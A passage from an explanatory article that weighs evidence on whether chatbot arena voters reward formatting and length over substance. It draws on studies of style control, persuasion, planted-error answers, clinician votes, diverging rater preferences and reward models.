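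Zilinskas and colleagues also compared these effects across types of request. Bold text went with more wins in requests for explanations (+26.7%), summaries (+34.7%) and advice (+38.9%), where a reader may want to find the main point quickly. In translations, where bold has no obvious purpose, the estimate was negative (−11.8%) but too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Code blocks went with more wins in coding (+13.1%) and translation (+23.2%), and slightly fewer in writing (−6.1%). They may help in translation because they set the translated text apart and make it easy to copy. If voters simply liked decoration, the effects would not vary with the task like this. The researchers treat these figures as exploratory because they sorted the prompts by keyword and about a third fell into no category.

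### Whether removing style brings the ranking closer to capability

Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th in the ranking and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. On the live Compar:IA site, which has style control on by default and uses a larger set of votes, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st in July 2026. Many readers would find the adjusted order more believable, which is only weak evidence for the adjustment, as it was for Arena's.

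A fairer check compares both rankings with tests that involve no votes. If formatting mostly draws votes away from the better model, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to measured capability. The researchers mainly used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and added six narrower tests. The figures below are rank correlations, which equal 1 when two rankings put the models in the same order and are near 0 when the orders are unrelated.

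| Benchmark | Models | Raw ranking | Formatting removed | All measured style removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | 0.635 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | 0.664 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.358 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| SciCode (scientific code) | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | 0.336 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | 0.303 |
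| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | 0.539 |

With formatting removed, the correlation fell on all seven benchmarks. This is the study's main support for the view that presentation belongs in the score, but it is weaker than it looks because none of the differences is statistically decisive. For the Epoch index, the change was −0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.079 to +0.054, so formatting control could have made the match somewhat better or somewhat worse. Seven declines out of seven would be striking if the tests were independent, but they score many of the same models. The models that moved furthest on the live site, GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, also had no matching entry in the Epoch index. With all style removed, the correlation with that index fell by 0.081, and the interval just includes zero. The only benchmark whose correlation rose when all style was removed was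 Aider Polyglot, and that result is based on ten models.

Removing the effect of presentation should bring the ranking closer to tests of knowledge and reasoning, whether presentation is a bias or has value of its own. If the ranking gets no closer, that suggests the models that format heavily also tend to be capable. Those models did have higher raw ratings (a correlation of 0.60), though the ratings come from the same votes. A laboratory that can afford to train a strong model may also be able to afford to polish its answers, in which case bold text would be a sign of capability without helping readers.

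Zilinskas and colleagues also compared their rankings with LMArena's, which also come from votes. Removing the effect of formatting improved the match slightly, but again by less than the uncertainty. They concluded that the adjustment changes what a ranking measures but doesn't show which version is better. They advised arenas to publish both versions and describe the adjustment as a choice. This would partly address the founders' worry about imposing an opinion, because readers could see how much the rankings depend on that choice.

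### Bold text in longer conversations

The same French votes also offer evidence against this view, because bold text had a smaller effect in longer conversations. Most people voted after a single exchange, but about 11% had sent at least two messages. An advantage of one standard deviation in bold text raised win odds by 30.1% in single-turn conversations but only 7.4% in multi-turn ones. Between equal models, those effects correspond to win rates of 56.5% and 51.8%. When the regression also included length and language, the effect of bold fell from 15.8% in single-turn conversations to 3.1% in multi-turn ones. The effects of length (10.9% to 7.7%) and vocabulary (16.2% to 13.7%) also fell, but not significantly.

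A critic would say that bold text makes a good first impression, and that people stop caring about it once they have seen how a model handles a follow-up question or a correction. If bold text mainly helped people find things, it should matter at least as much when there is more text to search. A preference that fades as people learn more about what they are judging looks like a bias.

Zilinskas and colleagues suggest a kinder explanation, that bold text and headers are useful cues when a voter has little else to go on, and less useful when the voter has other evidence. Research on learning gives this mixed support. Lorch and Lorch's finding about unfamiliar topics fits the explanation, but the 2018 meta-analysis did not find that signals helped people with little prior knowledge more than people with a lot.

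This comparison alone cannot establish either explanation, because users chose for themselves whether to continue a conversation. They may have continued because both first answers were poor, because the two were hard to tell apart, or because the task needed several steps. Any of these could change how much formatting matters. People who like to probe a model may also have cared less about bold text from the start, and without user identifiers in the data, researchers cannot follow one person across long and short conversations. The gap stayed almost the same when the researchers allowed the effect of formatting to differ by subject, but the conversations differ in other ways too.

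The counts of bold text also aren't quite comparable between the two groups, because the researchers counted it across all of a model's answers up to the vote. Ten extra bold passages are less noticeable spread over four answers than in one. A fair comparison would add or remove bold text at random in otherwise identical answers, and collect votes both after one exchange and after several. If the cue explanation is right, the change should sway more votes after one exchange.

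## The view that voters share a bias

A critic of the votes can accept that headings help readers and that fuller answers are often better, but doubt that voters choose answers for those reasons. The critic argues that most voters don't check whether an answer is right, and assume it is good because it is long and tidy. This shortcut picks the better answer whenever it is also the longer one, but it also rewards padding, and voters would stop using it if they checked the answers.

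### Length as a mental shortcut

The idea comes from research on persuasion in the 1980s. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed that people weigh a message's arguments only if they have both the motivation and the ability to do so. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) illustrates motivation with the example that people think harder about buying a house than about buying detergent. People who lack the motivation or the ability rely on cues that take little effort to judge, and Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists the number of arguments among them. In an experiment that Petty and Cacioppo published in 1984, people who seemed to rely on such cues agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three.

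Nine arguments contain more information than three, but Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, kept the number of arguments the same and varied their length. They asked 120 psychology students to list what they knew about protecting the environment and what they had done to protect it. A week or two later, each student read an interview with a biology graduate student who gave three reasons against environmental protection. Some students read strong reasons, with evidence from sources such as the *Wall Street Journal*, and others read weak ones. Each reason was either about 160 words long or roughly half that, with essentially the same information.

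The table shows averages of the published group means for the students' opinions after the interview, on a 15-point scale. A higher number means the interview persuaded them more.

| Students' knowledge | Long reasons | Short reasons | Strong reasons | Weak reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.4 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Medium | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 3.5 |
| High | 3.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Length swayed only the students who knew little, and only those who knew a lot were significantly more persuaded by strong reasons than by weak ones. However, each group had only 8 to 14 students, and the overall test of whether the effect of length depended on knowledge was not significant. When asked directly, even the least informed students rated the strong reasons as much more valid, so they had noticed the difference in quality even though it did not significantly change their opinions.

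Wood and colleagues suggest that people learn to treat length as a sign of strength because strong messages are usually longer. Chatbot users have good reason to use this rule, since they often ask about things they don't know, and arena voters face no consequences for picking the wrong answer. But arena voters ask their own questions, and those who plan to act on the answer have a motive to read it carefully.

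If people rely on length when they can't judge quality, length should matter more where answers are harder to check. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which compares what people say they want from AI with what they reward, offers some support. Answers one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher, compared with 1.93 points for the same increase, in standard deviations, in lists and headings. In conversations about controversial topics, the difference associated with length was 1.68 points larger, and relevance to the question counted for less. But controversial topics may need longer answers.

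### Why more voters don't help

Suppose one model gives short, correct answers and another gives long, wrong ones. Three voters in ten check the facts and choose the correct answer. If the other seven choose at random, the accurate model wins 65% of the votes (30% plus half of 70%), which puts it about 108 points ahead on Arena's scale.

If the seven who don't check all choose the longer answer, the correct model wins 30% of the votes and ends up about 147 points behind. More votes would not correct this, or any other bias that voters share. The number of checkers and the care they take haven't changed, only that the others now make the same mistake. If some of them went by length, others by tone and others by whichever answer loaded first, their mistakes would partly cancel out.

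### Answers with planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023) ran an early test of this argument in *Style Over Substance*. They had GPT-4 write 12 kinds of answer to each of 40 questions that needed no special expertise, then edited the answers by hand. Some answers were correct, while others had minor factual errors, major factual errors or mistakes in their English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and about 50 words. For a question about coping with stress, the answer with major errors recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

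Wu and Aji compared every kind of answer with every other kind on all 40 questions, in both orders, which made 5,280 comparisons. The judges were two AI models and 377 American crowd workers, who had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji called experts, judged a sample of 200 comparisons. The table shows some of the resulting Elo ratings, which start at 1000.

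| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 |
| Several minor errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Several major errors, 50 words | 937 | 832 | 710 |
| Bad grammar, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Among crowd workers, halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding about three major errors lowered it by only 66. They therefore rated the long answer with major errors 55 points above the short correct one, so it would be predicted to win 58% of comparisons between the two. The experts rated the short correct answer 137 points above the long one with major errors, but even they rated it about the same as a long answer with several minor errors.

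Cutting a correct answer from 100 words to 50 removes advice, so a preference for the longer version is easy to defend. That defense doesn't work for the answer with major errors, since much of its extra advice was wrong. Wu and Aji also asked the crowd workers to judge accuracy alone, but this was not enough to make them check it. Of the short answers, they gave the correct one 963 points and the one with major errors 955.

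Carelessness explains some of this. Judges who clicked at random would give every kind of answer a rating near 1000, and the crowd's ratings are much closer to 1000 than the experts' or GPT-4's. The crowd's choices also barely matched the experts' (a kappa of 0.08). But random clicking would not rank long wrong answers above short correct ones, so the votes look like a lot of noise with a modest shared preference for length.

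### Surge AI's audit of Arena votes

Surge AI, which supplies human data for training AI, argues that arena voters take no more care than paid crowd workers, even though they judge answers to their own questions. It reviewed 500 votes from LMArena and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, while the losing answer correctly explained that they differ. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another battle, about *The Wizard of Oz*, the winning answer placed one of Dorothy's lines in the wrong scene.

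The cake pan vote is an example of a preference leading a voter away from what they wanted. Surge AI believes the wrong answer won because it looked more confident, although one vote can't establish the reason. The company also says that voters skim for about two seconds, but gives no measurements. The effect of varied vocabulary in the French votes suggests that at least some arena voters read more closely than that.

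If voters picked between two answers at random, a reviewer would disagree with half of their votes, so Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate would mean that the votes were unrelated to quality. That is hard to reconcile with the French arena, where the unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with an index of benchmarks. The rate would make more sense if many of the 500 battles were close or if ties counted as disagreements, but Surge AI did not explain how it chose the votes or who reviewed them.

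The company also has an interest in the result, because it sells human labeling and Arena gets similar work from volunteers. Asplund's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs* describes how Arena draws five million people a month without paying them and sells the resulting rankings and analytics to laboratories. If those laboratories stop trusting unpaid votes, companies that provide paid raters stand to gain.

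### Whether readers catch mistakes

Controlled experiments give better evidence on how well people check AI answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with help from an AI model, which sometimes explained its answer. Explanations raised people's accuracy from 67.2% to 78.2% when the model was right, but lowered their accuracy to 17.2% when it was wrong. People also rated answers with explanations more highly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

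*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked at length and errors together. The researchers gave 24 professionals 15 reasoning problems, each with an AI model's analysis and conclusion, and asked whether the model was correct. In seven problems, the researchers had changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed from the analysis. A careful reader could catch the error without outside knowledge. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged the answer correctly, with 95% intervals.

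| Length of the AI answer | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13–42%) | 71% (53–85%) |
| Medium | 54% (36–71%) | 81% (72–88%) |
| Long | 31% (17–49%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Participants accepted most of the short and long wrong answers, and nearly half of the medium-length ones. This supports the claim that people often fail to check answers, but it fits less well with the idea that length impresses them. If it did, they should have been most suspicious of the short wrong answers, but they caught those least often.

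The comparison of lengths is also fragile. The seven wrong answers were split among three groups, with only two or three in each, so one unusually tricky problem could change the pattern. All the answers were between 42 and 150 words long, so even the "long" ones were brief for a modern chatbot.

### Whether expertise helps

If people use the shortcut because they can't judge the content, experts should need it less. Arena votes on citations are consistent with this. Like a long answer, an answer with many citations looks thorough and takes effort to check. In *Search Arena* (2025), where people compare models that search the web, an answer gained almost as much from citations that were irrelevant to its claims (a coefficient of 0.27) as from citations that supported them (0.29). Voters in *SciArena* (2025), where researchers compare answers about scientific literature, favored citations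 that were relevant and correctly attributed. Length also had a smaller effect in SciArena, with a coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 in Chatbot Arena and 0.33 in Search Arena. If two models are equally strong, an answer one standard deviation longer wins 53.5% of the time with a coefficient of 0.141, and 58.2% with 0.33. The sites differ in their questions and models as well as their voters, so expertise may not be the whole explanation.

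Expertise doesn't remove the preference for longer answers. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that human judges of research answers penalized mismatches between in-text citations and the reference list but still strongly favored length.

The largest study of expert votes, *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 26,804 blind votes by more than 700 clinicians on answers from 13 models. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including accuracy and harmlessness, with negative scores for answers that could mislead or harm. Winning answers tended to be longer than losing ones, but long answers failed on accuracy about twice as often as short ones (50% against 24%).

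Elhassan and colleagues describe the association between preference and safety as negative, but their published averages for 12 models show almost no association. The rank correlation is about −0.06 between preference and harmlessness and 0.04 between preference and accuracy. Even so, such a ranking would not help anyone choose a safe model. GPT-OSS-120B, the model clinicians preferred most, failed on harmlessness in 18.0% of ratings, while Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked second to last, failed in 6.8%. However, the models were not all tested on the same cases. Some had to interpret images of heart traces, where about 90% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness.

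Comparing the two answers within each vote is fairer, because both respond to the same case. In about 5,160 votes, the clinician who voted had also rated both answers.

| The chosen answer's rating | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the rejected answer's | 54.0% | 61.0% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues stress that in 46% of votes the chosen answer was no better on harmlessness, but in most of those votes the two answers had the same rating. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the less harmful answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. Since the winning answers tended to be longer and were almost never less accurate, the longer answer in a pair can't usually have been the worse one. Long answers probably have a high failure rate largely because harder cases call for longer answers and produce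 more mistakes.

These percentages may make the votes look better than they were, since a clinician who liked an answer may have rated it higher on everything. The study's other main result has a similar problem. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted the votes slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (pseudo-R², a measure of fit, was 0.588 against 0.551). Elhassan and colleagues call the first group "surface" features, but clarity and completeness were also rated by clinicians, and a medical answer that omits a warning sign is incomplete in a way that matters to the patient.

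In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) compared lay and clinical judgments of AI replies to people in distress. Two clinically trained raters and 94 American adults checked the same replies for endorsement, which means agreeing with the user's account of what happened or who is to blame. The majority of lay raters caught 18 of the 30 instances that both trained raters had marked (60%), even though the researchers had told them what to look for. Replies written in the role of a friend contained more endorsement than those written in the role of a therapist, but lay raters found them about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4).

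Lay raters seem to miss some of what clinicians see, but the finding concerns endorsement of the user, not length. Endorsement is not always a mistake, since someone whose partner has lied to them may be right about who is to blame. The trained raters also found endorsement hard to judge, with a kappa of 0.40, compared with 0.80 for comforting language.

### How often the shortcut misleads voters

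This evidence doesn't show that most votes are mistaken. Wu and Aji wrote errors into most of their answers, and Surge AI picked its two examples to make a point. The shortcut changes the result only when the longer answer is worse and the voter doesn't notice. Nobody has measured how often that happens in an arena. Today's strongest models probably give two correct answers to many everyday questions, and a voter who then chooses the fuller one has made no factual mistake.

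People also don't follow length as closely as the critic's account suggests. *JudgmentBench* (2026) built answers of known quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Judges who always picked the longer answer would have been right almost every time. The human judges picked the better one only 66.9% of the time, so they must have been responding to something else as well, or choosing carelessly.

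Some of the preference for length remains among people who check answers for errors. When Wu and Aji asked about helpfulness separately, their experts, who were better at spotting errors than the crowd workers, rated the long correct answer 229 points above the short one, while the crowd workers rated it only 62 points higher. A clinician may likewise prefer the longer of two equally safe answers because it includes the reasoning or the next steps, and a harmlessness rating would not measure that preference.

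This reply is a better defense of most individual votes than of the ranking. In November 2026, Arena's top two models were so close that one extra win per hundred votes, from voters who don't check the answers, could change their order even if the other 99 votes were sound.

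## The view that style divides people more than the average shows

A style coefficient is an average over everyone who voted. Suppose 80 raters in 100 choose a list over a paragraph 70% of the time, and the other 20 choose the paragraph 70% of the time. Lists win 62% of the votes, just as they would if all 100 raters chose them 62% of the time. The average shows a preference for lists that one rater in five doesn't share. Arena's votes are poorly suited to revealing such a split, because finding one takes several raters for each pair or many votes from each rater.

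### Pairs on which raters disagree

Most public preference datasets contain one judgment per pair, because only one person judged the pair or because the publisher merged several judgments. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual judgments behind two datasets previously public only in merged form. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four raters from a pool of 189. The raters chose an answer or declared a tie, and marked whether their choice was slightly or significantly better. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five raters from a pool of roughly 1,000. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, and the researchers treated a one-point gap as a slight preference and a larger gap as a significant one.

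Zhang and colleagues called preferences diverging when raters preferred different answers in the same pair and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Agreement was low in both datasets, with weighted kappas of 0.27 and 0.39, respectively, where large disagreements count more than small ones.

To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then coded 50 new pairs from each dataset. The table shows how often the main causes appeared in the sampled disagreements. One pair can have several causes. Most of the causes missing from the table concern refusals.

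| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |

In one MultiPref example, a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was a 356-word numbered list of considerations, and the other was a 53-word explanation that it depends on the person. In a HelpSteer2 example about two styles of Chinese hot pot, one answer had a numbered list of the differences and the other had a heading for each style.

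Length was the most common reason raters diverged in both datasets, even though longer answers win on average. If the samples are representative, raters diverged at least partly over length on about 15% of all MultiPref pairs (38% of 39%) and 11% of HelpSteer2 pairs. For format, the figure is about 8% in both. These estimates are rough because the samples were small and the coders agreed only moderately on the exact set of causes (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

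### Different tastes or inconsistent raters

Zhang and colleagues concluded that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not mistakes. The share of diverging pairs alone can't establish this, because careless raters with identical tastes also disagree. If four raters had the same preferences but each picked the other answer by accident on one pair in ten, they would fail to agree unanimously on about 34% of pairs ($1 - 0.9^4 - 0.1^4$), close to MultiPref's 39%.

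People change their minds about close calls. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. Their original "slightly better" judgments proved so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The definition of diverging preferences removes some of this noise by excluding pairs on which every preference was slight, but it still counts a pair if one rater strongly prefers one answer and another slightly prefers the other.

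A stricter count includes only pairs where at least one rater significantly preferred one answer and at least one other rater significantly preferred the other. That leaves 74 of the 500 MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues set aside for testing (15%), and 69 of 576 in HelpSteer2 (12%). These disagreements are less likely to be accidents, although a rater who misses an error can strongly prefer the wrong answer.

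Even a strong disagreement over length doesn't show that one rater generally likes short answers and another likes long ones. The rater who wanted a short answer about the necklace might want a long one about the hot pots. Researchers have to follow each rater over many pairs of answers to separate lasting differences between people from reactions to a particular pair.

### How reward models score divisive pairs

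Zhang and colleagues also tested whether reward models can distinguish pairs of answers that divide raters from pairs they agree on. They trained Bradley–Terry reward models either on the majority's choice for each pair or on every rater's choice separately. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the answer it scored higher, where 50% would mean it scored both equally.

| Type of pair | MultiPref, majority choices | MultiPref, all choices | HelpSteer2, majority choices | HelpSteer2, all choices |
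|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most raters declared a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |

The models predicted a clear winner on diverging pairs almost as confidently as on pairs where raters agreed. In MultiPref, they were most confident on the pairs that divided raters most strongly. Training on every choice made the models less confident overall but didn't help them identify the divisive pairs. A likely reason is that raters disagree most strongly when two answers look very different. A model that has learned that longer answers usually win would confidently predict a win for the 356-word answer about necklaces, whether or not raters disagree about it.

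A single score per answer also represents disagreement poorly. If half the raters strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other, a Bradley–Terry model can at best give both the same score, as it would if no rater had a preference.

Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict each answer's average score and how much raters' scores would vary. On MultiPref, it predicted individual choices as well as the standard model (66.4% against 66.3%) and was better at finding pairs of answers that raters strongly disagreed about. Its AUROC on that task, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect sorting, was 0.615, compared with 0.458 for the standard model. The model is still far from reliable at this, but its result suggests that the disagreement isn't all random, because random disagreement would be hard to predict from the text of the answers.

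### Finding features without choosing them in advance

Arena decided beforehand to measure headers, lists and emojis, so it could not discover a preference that nobody had thought of. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) used a method that finds the features automatically. They first converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers (here 1,536) that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's shows how the two differ, but only as numbers that no human can interpret.

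To make the difference between two answers readable, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild each difference from a limited set of features. It had 32 features and could use only about four for each pair, which pushes each feature towards one recognizable contrast, such as answers with emojis against answers without them. A positive value means the first answer has more of the feature, a negative value means the second does, and zero means they don't differ in that respect.

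The features come without names, so for each one the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs with large values and asked what distinguished the answers. A smaller AI model then used the description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if these labels matched its values better than chance. They also checked the features against 5,000 pairs for which raters had explained their choices. Of these explanations, 60% matched at least one of the features active in that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

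The last step is a regression much like style control:

$$P(\text{first answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the value of feature $j$, $\ell$ is the difference in word count and $\alpha$ is a constant. The slope $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature is associated with winning when the two answers are equally long. As in Arena's analysis, these slopes show only correlation. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, because correctness might outweigh everything else.

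### Lists and paragraphs

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and found that structured formatting was consistently associated with winning. In Arena votes, using Markdown was associated with a win rate 19 percentage points higher. The difference was far larger in Community Alignment, a dataset in which raters choose among four answers that one model wrote to reflect different values. There, presenting information in paragraphs instead of a bulleted list was associated with a win rate 48 points lower. Of two otherwise evenly matched answers, the one in paragraphs would win about 26% of the time and the one with the list 74%.

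PRISM, a dataset of ratings that people from many countries gave to 21 models, contains a small exception. The full list of features in the 2025 preprint of *What's In My Human Feedback?* shows that PRISM answers without lists or step-by-step instructions had a win rate 5 points higher. Half of the first answers had 57 words or fewer, according to *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, so many had little to put in a list.

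On these averages, the preference for lists in Community Alignment looks close to a consensus. But the dataset also identifies its raters, many of whom judged a large number of conversations, so Movva and colleagues could estimate a separate slope for each person. Their model assumes that these slopes follow a normal distribution:

$$\beta_{j,a} \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta_j, \tau_j^2)$$

Rater $a$ has slope $\beta_{j,a}$ for feature $j$. The slopes have mean $\beta_j$ across all raters and standard deviation, or spread, $\tau_j$. If the spread were zero, everyone would respond to the feature equally. The researchers ran a regression for each rater, then combined the results, allowing for the uncertainty in each one. The spread therefore estimates real differences between raters and should not grow merely because some of them judged few pairs.

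The table shows the five features with the largest spread. The last column follows from the normal distribution with the given average and spread.

| Feature of the answer | Average slope | Spread | Raters leaning against the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
| Drafts in plain prose, without an outline or letter template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Direct, practical suggestions | +0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
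| Emphasis on sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |

The choice between paragraphs and lists divided raters more than any other feature, with almost twice the spread of the next. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs, which differs from the table's 19% only by rounding. Direct, practical suggestions had an average slope of about the same size, but raters in this dataset agreed much more about them, and only about 4% would lean against them.

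For an average rater, an answer one standard deviation more paragraph-like than an otherwise equal rival wins 41% of the time. It wins 31% of the time for a rater whose slope is one spread below average (−0.79), and 51% for a rater whose slope is one spread above (+0.05). Raters therefore differ more in how much they like lists than in whether they like them.

The 18% is an estimate from a fitted curve, not a count of people, and would change if the real distribution were lopsided or had two peaks. The ranking of features by spread seems more reliable, because it stayed much the same when the researchers used a different estimation method or split the raters in half.

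Some of the spread may also come from what people asked. Raters in Community Alignment started their own conversations, and someone who mostly asks for travel plans has more use for lists than someone who asks how to live with grief. One rater chose a list of stops for a bike tour because the format made the route easier to read and understand, but might well prefer paragraphs for another question. The preference for paragraphs varied significantly with age, education and gender, but people of different ages may also ask different questions, so this doesn't show whether the differences come from raters' tastes or from their questions.

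### Jokes and informality

Unlike most features, formatting had much the same effect in almost every dataset. Movva and colleagues had an AI model label 10,000 pairs from each dataset to compare other features. Flippant jokes were associated with more wins in Arena and on Reddit, where the votes are on comments written by people, but with fewer wins in HH-RLHF, a set of paid annotations that Anthropic published in 2022. An informal, expressive tone was also associated with more wins in Arena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature compared.

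An average over these datasets could therefore show almost no preference about informality, even though each dataset shows one. A developer who mixes them for training, as many do, would combine votes for informal answers with votes against them.

Arena's voters favored jokes and PRISM's participants disfavored them, which shows that a preference found in one setting may not hold in another. It doesn't show that people's tastes differ, because the datasets differ in their subjects and answers as well as their raters. PRISM encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and religion, and someone who enjoys a joke on Reddit may not want one in those conversations.

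### Rankings for individual voters

The largest claimed differences between individuals come from a study of Chatbot Arena votes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) took early votes from 13,383 users, selected the 115 who had judged at least 25 battles, and ranked the models separately for each. If everyone agreed, these rankings would match the overall one. Their average rank correlation with it was 0.43 using Elo ratings and only 0.04 using the Bradley–Terry model, which would make the public ranking useless to most of these users. The researchers concluded that many users have fundamentally different preferences.

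Most of the gap could be noise. The average user had about 59 prompts, and the votes covered 20 models, so a typical model appeared in about six of that user's battles. Over six battles, the standard error of a win rate is about 20 percentage points, which is more than enough to reorder the models even if all 115 users had the same taste. Bradley–Terry scores are especially unreliable with so few votes, because a model that wins all of its battles gets an extremely high score however few there were. Elo moves each score only gradually from a common starting point, which may be why it came closer to the overall ranking. Ranking the models separately from two halves of each user's votes would show how consistent each user's votes are, and so how much of the disagreement between users is real.

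### How much knowing the rater helps

If tastes differ in ways that matter, information about a rater should help predict that person's next choice. Movva and colleagues tested this on whether raters prefer paragraphs or lists. They fitted a general model on raters who had contributed few judgments. Then, for each of the more active raters, they adjusted only the model's slope for paragraphs, using between 1 and 16 of that person's conversations, and predicted the person's choices in the rest.

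Predictions improved steadily with more conversations, and the researchers needed fewer when they picked ones in which the answers differed most in their use of lists. But after 16 conversations, the gain in AUC (the same measure as AUROC) was only 1.1%. The gain was small partly because the list feature was active in only 16% of pairs, so knowing a rater's taste could not help with the other 84%. The improvement may be considerably larger for pairs in which only one answer has a list.

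*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* reached a similar result for PRISM's raters, using a wider range of personal information. The raters differed consistently in how much weight they gave to features such as length, but each rater's weights were hard to estimate from a median of six conversations. Personal information improved the prediction of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what raters have in common improved it by 1.11 points. The paper also cites a follow-up that brought back 530 PRISM participants two years later and found that training on a person's own ratings was only marginally better than training on everyone's.

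These results support the objection that 18% is a minority and most raters lean the same way. The minority's preference is also weaker. On the fitted curve, about 74% of raters have a slope below −0.1 and so lean at least slightly towards lists, 13% have a slope above +0.1 and lean towards paragraphs, and the remaining 13% hardly care. A developer choosing one format for everybody would still choose lists for the kinds of question in Community Alignment, and a ranking based on the average would describe most of its voters fairly well.

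The reply is weaker for length. Zhang and colleagues found many pairs of answers on which raters disagreed about the amount of detail, and there is no comparable estimate of the share of people who generally prefer the shorter answer. PRISM offers a hint that some of this variation reflects what people want. Participants who asked in written comments for shorter answers gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the comment came from an earlier conversation, and those who asked for longer answers gave it more. Participants' stated priorities among broad qualities such as factuality and creativity did not predict how much weight they gave length.

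## Do people still prefer longer, formatted answers when the content is the same?

The competing views predict different votes when an answer's style changes but its content doesn't. If presentation is part of a good answer, a clear layout should still win votes, but padding should lose them because it wastes the reader's time. If voters share a bias, padding should win votes too. If people disagree about style, voters should split over both layout and padding. Arena votes can't test these predictions, because style and content change together from one answer to the next.

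### How to make two versions of one answer

A counterfactual pair is two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature, such as length, with content kept as constant as possible. If raters choose the longer version more often, the length itself is probably the reason. Wood and colleagues used long and short versions of the same arguments in their 1985 persuasion study. Researchers now usually ask a language model to make an answer longer and change nothing else.

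Language models don't follow that instruction exactly. They also correct typos, smooth the grammar and tidy the layout, and a rater who prefers the new version may be responding to those changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposed rewriting the answer twice. To measure the effect of length, the model first lengthens the answer, then shortens the longer version. The researchers compare these two rewrites and leave out the original. Both rewrites have clean spelling and a tidy layout, so those side effects cancel.

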